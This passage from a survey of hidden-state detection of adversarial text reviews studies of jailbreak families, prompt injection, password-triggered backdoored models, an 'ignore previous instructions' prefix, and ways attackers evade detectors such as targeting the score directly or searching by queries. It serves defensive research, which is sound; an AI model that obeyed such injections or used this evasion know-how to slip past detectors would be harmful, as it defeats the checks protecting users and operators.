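Dang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did include jailbreaks in a later analysis, *TERM*. They plotted hidden-state changes in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a decoder-only chat model, for seven families of jailbreaks, including role-play, coded messages, requests in other languages and strings of tokens found by automated search. For each prompt, they measured how the twelfth layer changed the last token's state, averaged this change over up to eight steps of generation, and scaled the result to length 1. Because of this scaling, the plots can show whether jailbreaks and benign prompts produce changes in different directions, but not which produce larger changes.

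They drew separate t-SNE plots with four benign reference sets: harmless instructions, school mathematics problems, general requests and a mixture. The layout changed with the reference set, but the jailbreak families never all fell in a single region. Some families formed their own clusters, while others overlapped with one another or lay close to benign prompts. In a matching set of PCA plots, some families also overlapped with XSTest, a collection of harmless prompts that contain alarming words.

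Some of the change between plots comes from the plotting methods. Dang and colleagues fitted PCA separately for each reference set, so the same jailbreak could move between plots because the axes had changed. They used identical t-SNE settings throughout, but each dot's position still depends on all the others. The spread of the families is more informative, since it suggests that a detector fitted to one kind of jailbreak could miss another. The families could still all share a direction in the full space, as the example with eight texts illustrates. Dang and colleagues make the same point and treat the plots as qualitative.

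### Measuring overlap layer by layer

Judging dozens of plots by eye is slow and subjective, so Valentim, Antunes and Lourenço (2024), in *Exploring Layerwise Adversarial Robustness Through the Lens of t-SNE*, reduced each plot to a number. They attacked images that a classifier had labelled correctly, then made a t-SNE plot of the clean and attacked versions at each layer. If $y_i$ is the position of clean image $i$ and $\hat{y}_i$ that of its attacked version, the two overlap when

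$$\|y_i - \hat{y}_i\| < \min_{j:\ \text{class}(j) \neq \text{class}(i)} \|y_i - y_j\|$$

A clean image and its attacked version overlap if the attack moved the image less than the distance to the nearest clean image of another class. If that distance is 5 units, a shift of 2 counts as overlap and a shift of 7 does not. The measure is the share of pairs that overlap, so 1 means the attack barely disturbed the layer and 0 means it moved every image a long way.

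Valentim and colleagues tested this only on small photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset, with two convolutional networks, a type of image model. Overlap was close to 1 in the first layers and close to 0 by the last. In one network, it dropped sharply in between, recovered to nearly 1, then dropped again. The network might have corrected the disturbance for a while, but the dip could also be an artefact of making a new t-SNE plot for each layer. Applying the same rule to distances between the original vectors would help to show which explanation is right.

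Translation and summarisation have no class labels, so a version of the measure for encoder-decoder models would need a different basis for comparison, perhaps the distance to the nearest unrelated sentence. Such a measure could help to choose which layer a detector uses, but it could not serve as the detector because it needs the clean original of every attacked text.

### A procedure for an honest plot

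1. Match the texts. Compare adversarial texts with benign ones of similar length and topic, ideally including their own originals. Then colour the same plot by length and by topic. If either colouring explains the gap as well as the attack does, the plot is not evidence of a difference caused by the attack.

2. Fit the projection on benign texts. With PCA, use one benign set to find the components, then plot the adversarial texts alongside a second benign set. This prevents the attacks from influencing the axes. It can also hide them, so add a density curve of each text's distance from the plane of the plot. In the example with eight texts, this distance is 0 for every benign text and 2 for every adversarial one.

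3. Fix the random seed and settings before looking at the result, and report them. t-SNE and UMAP usually need all the texts together from the start, so the caption should mention this. Repeat the plot with a few other seeds and perplexities, and distrust a gap that appears in only one of them.

4. Check the result in the full space. For each text, find the ten nearest neighbours among the original vectors, leaving out its own original or attacked version, and count how many have the same label. With equal classes and no real difference, about half should. A simple classifier that has to label new texts is a second check, provided that each original and its attacked version are both in the training set or both in the test set.

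## Testing whether two sets of hidden states differ

Readers of a plot have to judge by eye whether two groups of dots differ. A two-sample test instead calculates a p-value, which is the probability of getting a difference at least as large as the observed one if benign and adversarial hidden states come from the same distribution. This assumption is called the null hypothesis. Researchers usually call a difference significant if the p-value is below 0.05.

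A significant result means the two batches differ in some way. Detection is harder because it requires assigning a single text to one group.

### Significant differences that are hard to detect

Suppose a score follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 for benign texts and on 0.5 for adversarial ones. A simple test divides the difference between the two averages by its standard error. With $n$ texts in each group, the expected result is

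$$z = \frac{0.5}{\sqrt{1/n + 1/n}} = 0.5\sqrt{n/2}$$

For 1,000 texts per group, $z$ is about 11.2 and the p-value is below $10^{-28}$. Nobody could reasonably doubt that the groups differ.

The AUROC, however, is $\Phi(0.5/\sqrt{2})$, or about 0.64, where $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard bell curve below $x$. A threshold of 1.645 flags 5% of benign texts and catches $1 - \Phi(1.645 - 0.5)$ of the adversarial ones, or only about 13%.

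More data makes $z$ larger but does nothing for the other two numbers, which depend only on how far apart the curves are. The same $z$ can therefore go with a useless detector or an excellent one:

| Distance between the curves (standard deviations) | Texts per group | $z$ | AUROC | Attacks caught at a 5% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 100,000 | 11.2 | 0.51 | 5.5% |
| 0.5 | 1,000 | 11.2 | 0.64 | 13% |
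| 3.3 | 23 | 11.2 | 0.99 | 95% |

In early work on other kinds of models, Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues (2017) tested batches of handwritten digits, Android malware and medical data in *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples*. Batches of 50 adversarial inputs were often enough to reveal a difference, but the test could not identify which individual inputs were adversarial.

A batch test can still be useful when the goal is to judge a batch as a whole. For example, a translation service could compare 1,000 requests from one account with 1,000 ordinary ones. The test is weaker if the account mixes attacks with normal requests. If one request in ten is an attack that raises the score by 0.5, the average rises by only 0.05 and the expected $z$ falls to 1.1, which is not significant.

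### Three tests

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test compares two sets of single numbers, such as positions along one principal component. If $F(t)$ is the share of benign texts at or below $t$, and $G(t)$ is the same share for adversarial texts, the test statistic is

$$D = \max_t |F(t) - G(t)|$$

For the bell curves half a standard deviation apart, the gap is widest at 0.25, where $F$ is 60% and $G$ is 40%, so $D$ is about 0.20. With 1,000 texts per group, a $D$ above about 0.061 is significant at the 5% level. If adversarial texts tend to score higher, $D$ is also the largest difference any threshold can achieve between the share of attacks caught and the false positive rate. Here, the threshold that achieves it is 0.25, which catches 60% of attacks and flags 40% of benign texts.

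The researcher has to choose which number to test. Testing each of 768 coordinates at a cutoff of 0.05 would produce about 38 significant results on average even if nothing differed. To avoid this, the researcher can use separate texts to choose a single direction to test, or divide the cutoff by the number of tests.

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares whole vectors. It needs a kernel, which is a formula for the similarity of two vectors. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel $k(a,b) = \exp(-\|a-b\|^2/2\sigma^2)$, which is 1 for identical vectors and close to 0 for distant ones. If $x$ and $x'$ are random benign states, and $y$ and $y'$ random adversarial ones, then

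$$\text{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}[k(x,x')] + \mathbb{E}[k(y,y')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(x,y)]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ means the average. Suppose the average similarity is 0.8 within each group and 0.7 across groups. The squared MMD is then 0.8 + 0.8 − 1.4 = 0.2. If the two distributions are identical, it is 0. With $n$ texts in each group, the usual estimate is

$$\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i \neq j}\big[k(x_i,x_j) + k(y_i,y_j) - k(x_i,y_j) - k(y_i,x_j)\big]$$

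A permutation test turns this estimate into a p-value. It pools the states, shuffles the labels "benign" and "adversarial", and computes the estimate again. After $B$ shuffles, the p-value is

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of shuffled results at least as large as the real one}}{B + 1}$$

which is the version given in *Modelling phylogeny in 16S rRNA gene sequencing datasets using string-based kernels* (2022). If none of 999 shuffles matches the real result, $p$ is 0.001.

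The result of an MMD test can depend on the kernel. Earlier work had found that MMD could not distinguish adversarial images from ordinary ones, and Gao, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Maximum Mean Discrepancy Test is Aware of Adversarial Attacks*, reproduced this failure with a Gaussian kernel on small photographs. The test detected the attacks when they instead built a kernel from the hidden features of a trained image classifier and tuned it to maximize the test's sensitivity. A non-significant result with an untuned kernel is therefore weak evidence that two sets of states are the same.

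Tuning the kernel is harder when the attacks are varied. *Detecting Machine-Generated Texts by Multi-Population Aware Optimization for Maximum Mean Discrepancy* (Zhang, Song et al., 2024) tunes a kernel to separate human writing from the output of several language models. Adding models made the MMD estimate more variable and the test less reliable. The paper therefore leaves $\mathbb{E}[k(y,y')]$ out of the tuning objective, so that the kernel does not have to make all machine-written texts look alike. Attacks on a translator range from misspellings to injected instructions, so they could cause the same problem.

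The classifier two-sample test is the closest of the three to an actual detector. Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, describe the procedure: label the two groups 0 and 1, shuffle them together, train a classifier on one part and measure its accuracy on the rest. If the groups have the same distribution and size, the accuracy on $n$ held-out texts is approximately normal, with a mean of 1/2 and a variance of $1/4n$. If the classifier's true accuracy is $1/2 + \epsilon$, the chance of a significant result at level $\alpha$ is about

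$$\Phi\left(\frac{\epsilon\sqrt{n} - \Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha)/2}{\sqrt{1/4 - \epsilon^2}}\right)$$

A classifier with 60% accuracy gives a significant result about 64% of the time with 100 held-out texts, and almost always with 1,000. With 10,000, 53% accuracy is six standard errors above chance, even though the classifier misclassifies about 47% of texts. Anyone who reports the p-value should therefore also report the accuracy.

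*Two-sample test based on Self-Organizing Maps* (2022) points out two weaknesses of testing with a classifier. Setting aside texts to train the classifier leaves fewer for the test, which matters with small datasets. Counting only right and wrong answers also makes the test less sensitive. Lopez-Paz and Oquab suggest using a continuous measure of the classifier's error instead.

All these tests can detect differences unrelated to an attack. In one of Lopez-Paz and Oquab's experiments, the classifier test always distinguished machine learning papers in one subject category from those in another. A useful control is to run the same test on two benign sets that differ in topic or length as much as the benign and adversarial sets do.

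### Pairs and near-copies

The permutation test assumes that the pooled states are exchangeable under the null hypothesis, as *A Kernel Two-Sample Test Invariant under Group Action* (2026) explains. That is, any reshuffling of the labels would have been equally likely. An original sentence and its attacked copy violate this assumption because they share a topic and most of their words. The correct procedure keeps each pair together and swaps its two labels with probability 1/2.

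Pairing can make a test far more sensitive. Suppose again that attacks raise a score by half a standard deviation, and that the scores of an original and its attacked copy have a correlation of 0.9. The difference within a pair has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2(1-0.9)}$, or about 0.45, times that of the scores. With 1,000 pairs, $z$ is about 35, compared with 11 without pairing, and 20 pairs are enough for a $z$ of 5. The AUROC is still 0.64, because a detector in use has no original to subtract.

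Putting one sentence of an original-attacked pair in the training set and the other in the test set can distort a classifier test. A classifier that copies the label of the nearest training example may match an attacked sentence to its original and label it benign, which can push accuracy below 50%.

Several attacks on the same original cause a different problem because they are not independent. A thousand attacks on ten sentences may contain little more information than ten independent attacks. Gao and colleagues made four adversarial versions of each image and found that the ordinary permutation test then gave false alarms more than 5% of the time. They corrected this with a wild bootstrap, which uses correlated random weights to simulate the dependence between observations. With text, it is simpler to keep one attack per original.

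### Describing the shape of a cloud

Persistent homology describes the shape of a set of points at every scale. It places a ball around each point and grows all the balls at the same rate. When two balls touch, it draws a line between their centres. When three points are all joined to each other, it fills in the triangle between them.

Two kinds of feature, components and loops, appear and vanish as the balls grow. A component is a group of connected points. Each point starts as its own component, and components merge as lines connect them. A loop is a ring of lines around a hole, and it vanishes when triangles fill the hole.

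Four points at the corners of a square with sides of length 1 start as four components. When the balls around them reach a diameter of 1, neighbouring corners connect, leaving one component and a loop around the edge. At a diameter of about 1.41, the balls at opposite corners touch, triangles fill the square, and the loop vanishes.

A barcode records this history with one bar per feature, which starts at the diameter where the feature appears and ends where it vanishes. The square has four component bars that start at 0. Three end at 1 and the fourth never ends. Its one loop bar runs from 1 to 1.41. Long bars usually reflect large-scale structure, while short ones are often noise. Real data can produce thousands of bars, so researchers summarise them with statistics such as the number of loops and the average bar length.

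### Barcodes from thousands of prompts

*Holes in Latent Space* (Fay, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used barcodes to compare normal and adversarial hidden states, and reported "near-perfect separation". The final version, *The Shape of Adversarial Influence* (Fay, García-Redondo and colleagues, 2026), covers six decoder-only models from the Phi-3, Mistral and Llama 3 families, with 3.8 to 70 billion parameters.

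They studied two types of attack. In the first, which they tested on all six models, a document supplied with the user's request contained an injected instruction. In the second, they trained Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B to answer questions wrongly unless the prompt contained a password.

Each prompt contributed one point per layer, the hidden state of its last token. For each layer examined, Fay and colleagues drew 64 samples of 4,096 normal states and 64 samples of 4,096 adversarial ones. They computed a barcode for each sample, reduced it to 41 statistics, and discarded statistics that were highly correlated with others. A logistic regression trained on 70% of the barcodes correctly classified all the remaining barcodes for every model.

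It classified samples of thousands of prompts, so this result does not show that barcodes can flag one malicious prompt. A single prompt is a single point, and its barcode is one infinite bar whatever the prompt contains. Samples of only 100 states were enough for perfect accuracy in the middle and last layers of Mistral 7B. But each sample was entirely normal or entirely adversarial, and telling these apart is easier than finding a few attacks among ordinary requests.

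The samples also overlapped. The injection dataset has about 62,000 prompts, but 64 samples of 4,096 require 262,144 draws for each class, so many prompts must have appeared in both training and test barcodes. The perfect score shows that these two collections have different shapes, but not how well the method would handle a new collection of attacks.

Adversarial states were usually more spread out and formed fewer loops, which appeared later and lasted longer. In the middle layer of Mistral 7B, samples without injections had about 155 more loops on average than samples with them. Fay and colleagues call this change "topological compression", meaning that the structure becomes simpler even though the points move apart. However, the smallest Phi-3 model had more loops under attack in its last layer, and the number of loops showed no consistent trend in the 70-billion-parameter Llama.

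Their comparison with simpler methods is more relevant to detection. They trained linear classifiers on individual hidden states from Mistral 7B, 1,000 from clean prompts and 1,000 from prompts with injections. Linear discriminant analysis reached 99.5% accuracy in the first layer and 100% in the other four layers tested. Logistic regression reached 87% in the first layer and at least 99.5% in the others. The barcodes reached 100% in the first layer, but each barcode is computed from thousands of prompts, so the comparison is not fair. The injected tasks came from safety and security benchmarks, so the linear classifiers may have partly recognised the tasks' subject matter.

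Fay and colleagues also computed a barcode from a single prompt. They plotted each coordinate of the hidden state as a point on a plane, using its values in two layers as the point's position. Averaged over 1,000 prompts of each kind, the total length of the loop bars differed between clean and poisoned prompts, and the difference largely disappeared when they shuffled the coordinates. They did not use these barcodes to classify individual prompts. As with the bell curves, the averages could differ clearly even if most individual values overlap.

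A further test used injections from a public competition, including some that contestants had designed to evade an existing detector based on hidden states. The attacks produced 4 loops, compared with 12 for clean texts. However, the clean barcode had 64 component bars and the adversarial one had 50. Each point normally contributes one such bar, so the adversarial cloud probably had fewer points, which could itself reduce the number of loops. The contestants were not trying to evade barcodes, so the test did not include an adaptive attack on the topological method.

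### Barcodes from one text

*The Shape of Vulnerability* (Tsai, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026), from the ACL student research workshop, computes barcodes from attention maps instead of hidden states. An attention map is a table of the self-attention weights between tokens. The distance between two tokens is 1 minus the average of their weights in the two directions. The points are the tokens of one text, so each text has its own barcode.

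They tested five encoder-only models (BERT, RoBERTa, DistilBERT, ELECTRA and CodeBERT) and one decoder-only model (DistilGPT2), but no encoder-decoders. They generated 20 samples per condition for each model, and 50 for some plots. The adversarial texts were ordinary prompts with a prefix, such as a warning that high performance might lead to compliance reviews, or an order to ignore previous instructions.

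In the plots, loops from adversarial texts were shorter-lived and clustered more tightly. Tsai and colleagues also call this topological compression, but in *The Shape of Adversarial Influence* the loops lasted longer under attack. Both results can be true, since one study describes clouds of prompts and the other tokens within a prompt, but they do not support a single signature of adversarial text.

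The prefix also makes the text longer, which adds points to the cloud and spreads attention over more tokens. A harmless prefix of the same length would have been a useful control. It is unclear whether the attacks worked, because the example outputs are illustrations rather than real outputs, and encoder-only models such as BERT do not generate replies that a prefix could disrupt.

The study compares plots and distances between barcodes, but does not test a detector on individual texts. Twenty samples would also be too few to establish a low false positive rate. If a detector flagged none of 20 benign texts, its true false positive rate could still be as high as about 14%, at 95% confidence.

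Computing one barcode per text could still work for encoder-decoder models. The encoder produces a cloud of token states for each input, and its self-attention maps are square, as Tsai and colleagues' method requires. Cross-attention maps don't meet this requirement because their rows are output tokens and their columns are input tokens, so each weight has no reverse weight to be averaged with. A first experiment could compute barcodes from the encoder's token states for attacked and benign texts of equal length, then measure the AUROC on new texts. It should include a linear classifier on the pooled vectors for comparison, since simple classifiers did so well on individual prompts in the decoder-only experiments.

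## Scoring one input by its distance from normal text

A detector can check a single text by comparing it with earlier benign texts, whereas a two-sample test needs a group of texts. A researcher first records the model's hidden states for many benign texts and describes their distribution. The detector then scores each new text by how far its hidden states lie from that distribution. The basic version needs no examples of attacks, so it might catch new kinds of attack.

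Most tests of these scores on adversarial text date from 2022 and 2023 and used encoder-only classifiers built on BERT or its close relative RoBERTa. They provide useful background but no direct evidence about encoder-decoder models.

### The Mahalanobis score

The simplest description of a cloud is a Gaussian, which is a bell curve in many dimensions. It has a centre $\mu$, the average of the benign vectors, and a covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which contains the variance of each coordinate and the covariance of each pair. For vectors with $d$ coordinates, the density at a point $z$ is

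$$p(z) = \frac{1}{(2\pi)^{d/2}|\Sigma|^{1/2}}\exp\left(-\tfrac{1}{2}(z-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu)\right)$$

where $|\Sigma|$ is the determinant of $\Sigma$. Taking the logarithm gives

$$\log p(z) = -\tfrac{1}{2}M(z) + \text{constant}, \qquad M(z) = (z-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu)$$

$M(z)$ is the square of the Mahalanobis distance. It rises as the density falls, so it can serve directly as a suspicion score.

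Suppose the cloud is centred on $(0,0)$ and has two uncorrelated coordinates with variances 4 and 0.25. The score is $z_1^2/4 + z_2^2/0.25$. The points $(2,0)$ and $(0,2)$ are equally far from the centre in ordinary distance, but the first scores 1 and the second 16. This is because the first point is one standard deviation from the centre, which is common, while the second is four standard deviations away.

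The score also depends on the covariances. If both coordinates have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.9, benign texts lie along a diagonal. The point $(1,1)$ scores about 1.05, while $(1,-1)$ scores 20, even though neither of its coordinates is unusual by itself.

With many coordinates, benign texts also get high scores. If their hidden states follow a Gaussian distribution, their scores have an average of $d$ and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2d}$, which is about 39 for $d = 768$. An attack that moves texts by five standard deviations in one direction adds only 25 to the average score, so the AUROC is about 0.67. If the detector used just 100 coordinates that still contained the whole shift, the AUROC would be about 0.87.

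### Subtracting the distance to a background

A text can be far from the benign cloud simply because it has an unusual topic or style. The relative Mahalanobis score tries to correct for this with a second Gaussian, fitted to a broad collection of background texts:

$$M_{\text{rel}}(z) = M(z) - M_0(z)$$

where $M_0(z)$ is the squared Mahalanobis distance to the background. Suppose the background has the same centre as before but variances of 4 and 4. Both $(2,0)$ and $(0,2)$ then score 1 against the background, so their relative scores are 0 and 15. The first coordinate cancels out because it varies as much in general text as in the benign set.

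Subtracting the background can also hide an attack. The point $(20,0)$ is ten standard deviations from the centre and has a plain score of 100, but its relative score is 0. The relative score therefore works best when attacks move texts in directions where the benign set varies less than general text does. Ren and colleagues used the relative score in their tests on unfamiliar texts in translation and summarisation.

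### Too many numbers to estimate

A covariance matrix for 768 coordinates has 768 variances and 294,528 distinct covariances, or 295,296 free entries in total. With 768 or fewer benign texts, the estimated matrix has no inverse, and the score cannot be computed without it.

Even 1,000 benign texts are too few to fit the Gaussian reliably. The texts used in the fit have an average score of about 767, but new benign texts from the same distribution average about 3,340, because the fit has adapted to chance features of the sample. A threshold based on the original 1,000 would flag practically every new text, so the threshold should be set on benign texts that were not used in the fit.

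Yoo, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Detection of Word Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, found that the hidden states of benign texts in BERT and RoBERTa barely varied in some directions, with variances of around $10^{-12}$. The score divides the squared distance from the centre along each direction by the variance, so an error of 0.001 in the centre's position along one of these directions can add a million to a text's score.

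Outliers in the benign set also distort the scores. For example, the benign values −1, 0, 0, 1 and 50 have an average of 10 and a variance of about 400, so a new text at 10 scores 0 and looks normal. Without the 50, the average is 0, the variance is 0.5, and the same text scores 200.

Yoo and colleagues addressed these problems with robust density estimation (RDE). It starts with the last-layer vectors that the classifier uses to label up to 8,000 training texts. Kernel PCA, a version of PCA that can follow curved patterns, reduces each vector to 100 coordinates, which cuts the covariance matrix to 5,050 free entries.

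RDE then fits one Gaussian to each class, such as positive and negative reviews, using the minimum covariance determinant (MCD). This method searches for the subset of texts that fills the smallest volume, where the subset by default contains slightly more than half of the class. Because trying every subset would take far too long, the algorithm fits a Gaussian to a starting subset, keeps the texts closest to its centre in Mahalanobis distance, and repeats until the subset stops changing. For a new text, RDE computes the density under the Gaussian for the classifier's predicted label, and a low density suggests an attack.

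Like a PCA plot, the reduction to 100 coordinates can leave out directions in which benign texts vary little. The Mahalanobis score is most sensitive in those directions. In the example with variances 4 and 0.25, keeping only the first coordinate reduces the score of $(0,2)$ from 16 to 0.

### RDE on text classifiers

Yoo and colleagues tested RDE on BERT and RoBERTa with four datasets: long film reviews (IMDB), restaurant reviews (Yelp), news items (AG-News) and single sentences from film reviews (SST-2). Four attacks replaced words to try to change the classifier's label. The normal and attacked texts came from different originals, and the main tests included only successful attacks. One attack succeeded too rarely on SST-2 to be included there, which left 30 combinations of dataset, attack and model.

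RDE had a higher AUROC than the three other methods in 29 of the 30 combinations. Those methods were a plain Gaussian, a detector that looks for rare words, and the improbability of the text under the language model GPT-2. In the remaining combination, the rare-word detector scored 0.867 and RDE scored 0.866.

The table compares RDE with the plain Gaussian in four of the combinations. TextFooler and PWWS replace words with synonyms, and BAE uses BERT to suggest replacements. "Caught" is the share of attacks detected at a false positive rate of 10%.

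| Dataset, model and attack | Plain: AUROC | Plain: caught | RDE: AUROC | RDE: caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, BERT, TextFooler | 0.945 | 86% | 0.977 | 97% |
| AG-News, RoBERTa, BAE | 0.915 | 68% | 0.953 | 89% |
| SST-2, BERT, PWWS | 0.784 | 23% | 0.866 | 54% |
| SST-2, RoBERTa, BAE | 0.779 | 37% | 0.806 | 52% |

RDE misses nearly half of the attacks in the last two rows, even though it flags one benign text in ten. Yoo and colleagues suggest that this is because the sentences in SST-2 are short. The median length is 16 words in SST-2, compared with 161 in IMDB.

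Most of the improvement on IMDB came from kernel PCA. Against TextFooler on BERT, the plain Gaussian caught 86.3% of attacks, ordinary PCA 89.5% and kernel PCA 96.3%. Adding MCD raised this only to 96.6%. MCD helped much more on SST-2, where it increased the share of PWWS attacks caught on RoBERTa from 53.1% to 67.7%.

### Why attacks on classifiers land outside the cloud

These results depend partly on when the attacker stops. Suppose positive reviews cluster around 5 on some coordinate and negative reviews around −5, each with a variance of 1, and the classifier's boundary is at 0. A typical attack edits a positive review until the label flips, and then stops. If the review ends up at −1, the classifier labels it negative, but it is four standard deviations from the centre of the negative reviews, which gives it a score of 16 (the distance squared). An attacker who kept editing until the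 review reached −4 would reduce the score to 1.

Yoo and colleagues continued each attack until the classifier assigned more than 90% probability to the wrong label. RDE's AUROC fell from 0.977 to 0.947 against TextFooler on BERT, and from 0.972 to 0.920 against PWWS on RoBERTa. The extended attacks change more words, so the GPT-2-based detector caught them slightly better. Briefly retraining the classifier on examples of the original attacks, so that it became less certain about them, raised the 0.920 to 0.945.

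An attacker with full access to the model can target the RDE score itself. Yoo and colleagues found that such attacks evade RDE but produce text with worse grammar and larger changes in meaning, which a person or another kind of detector might notice.

Failed attacks are also hard to detect. A stricter version of TextFooler, which allows only very close synonyms, succeeded on 11% of IMDB reviews against BERT. When Yoo and colleagues added failed attempts to the test, the AUROC for this attack and BAE dropped sharply, because some failed attempts are nearly identical to the original texts.

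Extending these results from classifiers to encoder-decoder models is risky. Training a classifier tends to cluster texts of the same class together, and an attack that barely succeeds may land in the sparse region between clusters. A translation model has no such classes and no boundary where an attack would naturally stop.

### Measuring distances to neighbours

A detector can also compare a text with its nearest neighbours, without fitting a Gaussian. Liu, Dras and Zhang tested two ways of doing this in *Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples Based on Distributional Characteristics of Data Representations* (2022).

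The first, local intrinsic dimensionality (LID), came from work on images. It estimates how many dimensions the cloud has around a given point. If points fill an $m$-dimensional space evenly, doubling the radius of a small ball multiplies the number of points inside it by $2^m$, so the spacing of the nearest neighbours reveals $m$. Let $r_i$ be the distance from a text $x$ to its $i$-th nearest neighbour. With $k$ neighbours, the estimate is

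$$\widehat{\text{LID}}(x) = -\left(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\log\frac{r_i(x)}{r_k(x)}\right)^{-1}$$

Neighbours at distances 1, 2 and 4 give an LID of about 1.4, while neighbours at 3.6, 3.8 and 4 give about 19. Multiplying every distance by ten changes neither value, because LID depends on the ratios between the distances and not on their absolute size.

The detector computes the local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) of the first token's hidden state at each of BERT's 12 layers. A logistic regression then uses the 12 values to classify the input as adversarial or benign.

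The second detector is MDRE, short for MultiDistance Representation Ensemble Method. It takes vectors for the text from BERT, RoBERTa, XLNet and BART. For each model, it measures the Euclidean distance from the text to the nearest training text that the attacked classifier gives the same label. A logistic regression combines the four distances. The hypothesis behind MDRE is that an attack pushes a text into another class's region without bringing it close to genuine members of that class.

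Both detectors need labelled attacks for training, unlike the basic Mahalanobis score. Liu and colleagues attacked a BERT classifier with misspellings, synonyms, and paraphrases made by translating text into another language and back. They used IMDB and MultiNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, with 3,240 to 12,299 successful attacks in each test. The benign texts were the originals of the attacked texts, so topic could not explain the results. Guessing would give 50% accuracy.

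| Dataset and attack | LID | MDRE | BART distance alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, misspellings | 91% | 92% | 90% |
| IMDB, synonyms | 84% | 76% | 69% |
| IMDB, paraphrases | 91% | 95% | 93% |
| MultiNLI, misspellings | 73% | 70% | 68% |
| MultiNLI, synonyms | 58% | 63% | 64% |
| MultiNLI, paraphrases | 61% | 68% | 67% |

Detection was much harder on MultiNLI. Its texts average 34 words, compared with 262 for IMDB, and its test texts came from different sources than its training texts. Liu and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the change of source, since a benign text from a new source may also lie far from every training text.

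The last column comes from BART, an encoder-decoder model, but the attacks targeted BERT, so it does not show how well BART's states reveal attacks on BART. Most of the attacks failed against BART, since a BART classifier still labelled 83% of the misspelled reviews and 84% of the reviews with synonyms correctly. Distance still detected misspellings with 90% accuracy, so heavy misspelling seems to change BART's vectors noticeably even when it does not change the answer. However, the misspelling attack could make up to 256 edits per review, and subtler attacks might change the vectors much less.

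### Counting texts on either side of a cut

*Toward Stronger Textual Attack Detectors* (Colombo, Picot and colleagues, 2023) proposed LAROUSSE, which measures how central a text is (called "data depth" in statistics) without using a covariance matrix.

LAROUSSE compares the classifier's last-layer vector for a new text with those for training texts that have the predicted label. In advance, it draws 10,000 random directions. For each one, it projects a random sample of 32 training vectors onto a line in that direction, cuts the line at a random point near the middle, and records the share of the sample on each side. It then finds which side of each cut the new text falls on and averages the shares recorded for those sides. The detector flags texts with a low average because they tend to fall on the side with fewer training vectors.

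For example, suppose five training texts have the values 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 in one direction, and LAROUSSE cuts at 2.5 and 3.5. A new text at 3 is on the same side as three of the five training texts at both cuts, so it scores 0.6. A text at 10 is on the same side as three texts at the first cut and two at the second, so it scores 0.5. A text at 1,000 also scores 0.5, because the score depends on how many training texts are on the same side, not how far away they are. This makes LAROUSSE less vulnerable to a few extreme values than the Mahalanobis score, but less sensitive to very large shifts.

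Colombo and colleagues compared the two scores on STAKEOUT, a benchmark with nine attacks, three datasets (IMDB, AG-News and SST-2) and classifiers based on BERT and RoBERTa. They repeated the tests with ten random selections of texts. They also tried both scores on the logits, the classifier's raw outputs for the labels. The false positive rates below are for thresholds that catch 90% of attacks.

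| Model and vector | Mahalanobis: AUROC | Mahalanobis: false positives | LAROUSSE: AUROC | LAROUSSE: false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, last layer | 0.888 | 49.7% | 0.920 | 32.1% |
| BERT, logits | 0.901 | 32.3% | 0.919 | 35.8% |
| RoBERTa, last layer | 0.899 | 44.1% | 0.934 | 29.0% |
| RoBERTa, logits | 0.900 | 31.9% | 0.928 | 32.1% |

LAROUSSE has a higher AUROC than the Mahalanobis score in every row. Its false positive rate is much lower on the last layer but slightly higher on the logits. The Mahalanobis baseline used the ordinary average and covariance, so the comparison does not show whether LAROUSSE would beat RDE. Even the best false positive rate, 29%, is too high for most uses.

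The averages also hide large differences:

- **Dataset.** SST-2 was harder than IMDB and AG-News, with the AUROC more than 15 points lower for some attacks.
- **Attack.** On SST-2, the false positive rate ranged from under 10% for the strict version of TextFooler to over 70% for a misspelling attack. Across the whole benchmark, though, word replacements were harder to detect than changes to letters.
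- **Success rate.** LAROUSSE had its clearest lead over the other detectors on three of the attacks that fooled the classifiers most often.
- **Model.** One word-replacement attack was hard to detect in BERT but easy in RoBERTa, where LAROUSSE's AUROC was above 0.96.
- **Benign texts.** On IMDB, merely drawing a different sample of clean reviews changed the false positive rate by more than 30 points for two attacks.

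The last of these is a reason to be cautious about small improvements, because the benign texts in the test could make a new detector appear much better than an old one.

Colombo and colleagues also argue that LAROUSSE is safer from gradient-based attacks because its score changes in steps and has no useful gradient. This protection is probably limited, because an attacker could search for a good LAROUSSE score by trying many edits, as the attacks in STAKEOUT already do, using about 800 queries on average. Liu and colleagues note that researchers had already found LID vulnerable in image models to an attack that uses a smooth approximation in place of a computation that has no usable gradient.

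### Fitting several classes together

Recent work has returned to the Mahalanobis score and tried to improve the covariance estimate. When benign texts fall into several classes, fitting each class separately leaves fewer texts for each matrix. Using the same matrix for every class ignores real differences. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Detection Framework for AI-Related Content and Artifacts*, look for a compromise by writing each off-diagonal entry of the covariance matrix for class $k$ as a product:

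$$\sigma_{ij}^{(k)} = \theta_{ij}\,\gamma_{ij}^{(k)}$$

All classes share $\theta_{ij}$, and each class $k$ has its own $\gamma_{ij}^{(k)}$. A penalty pushes weak entries towards zero. If $\theta_{ij}$ becomes zero, the method treats coordinates $i$ and $j$ as uncorrelated in every class, so there are fewer numbers to estimate.

Zhang and colleagues combine this with two versions of MCD. The casewise version drops whole texts that look like outliers, as RDE does. The cellwise version can drop a single coordinate of a text and keep the rest. A new text's score is its squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class. Computing this score requires no predicted label, so the method might suit a translation model whose benign texts come from a few known subject areas.

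They prove that the estimates tolerate a lot of contamination. With 1,000 texts per class, of which the casewise version keeps 750, an adversary could replace up to 250 texts in each class and still not push the estimated centres or variances towards infinity. The estimates could still be inaccurate, so the proof doesn't guarantee that the detector works.

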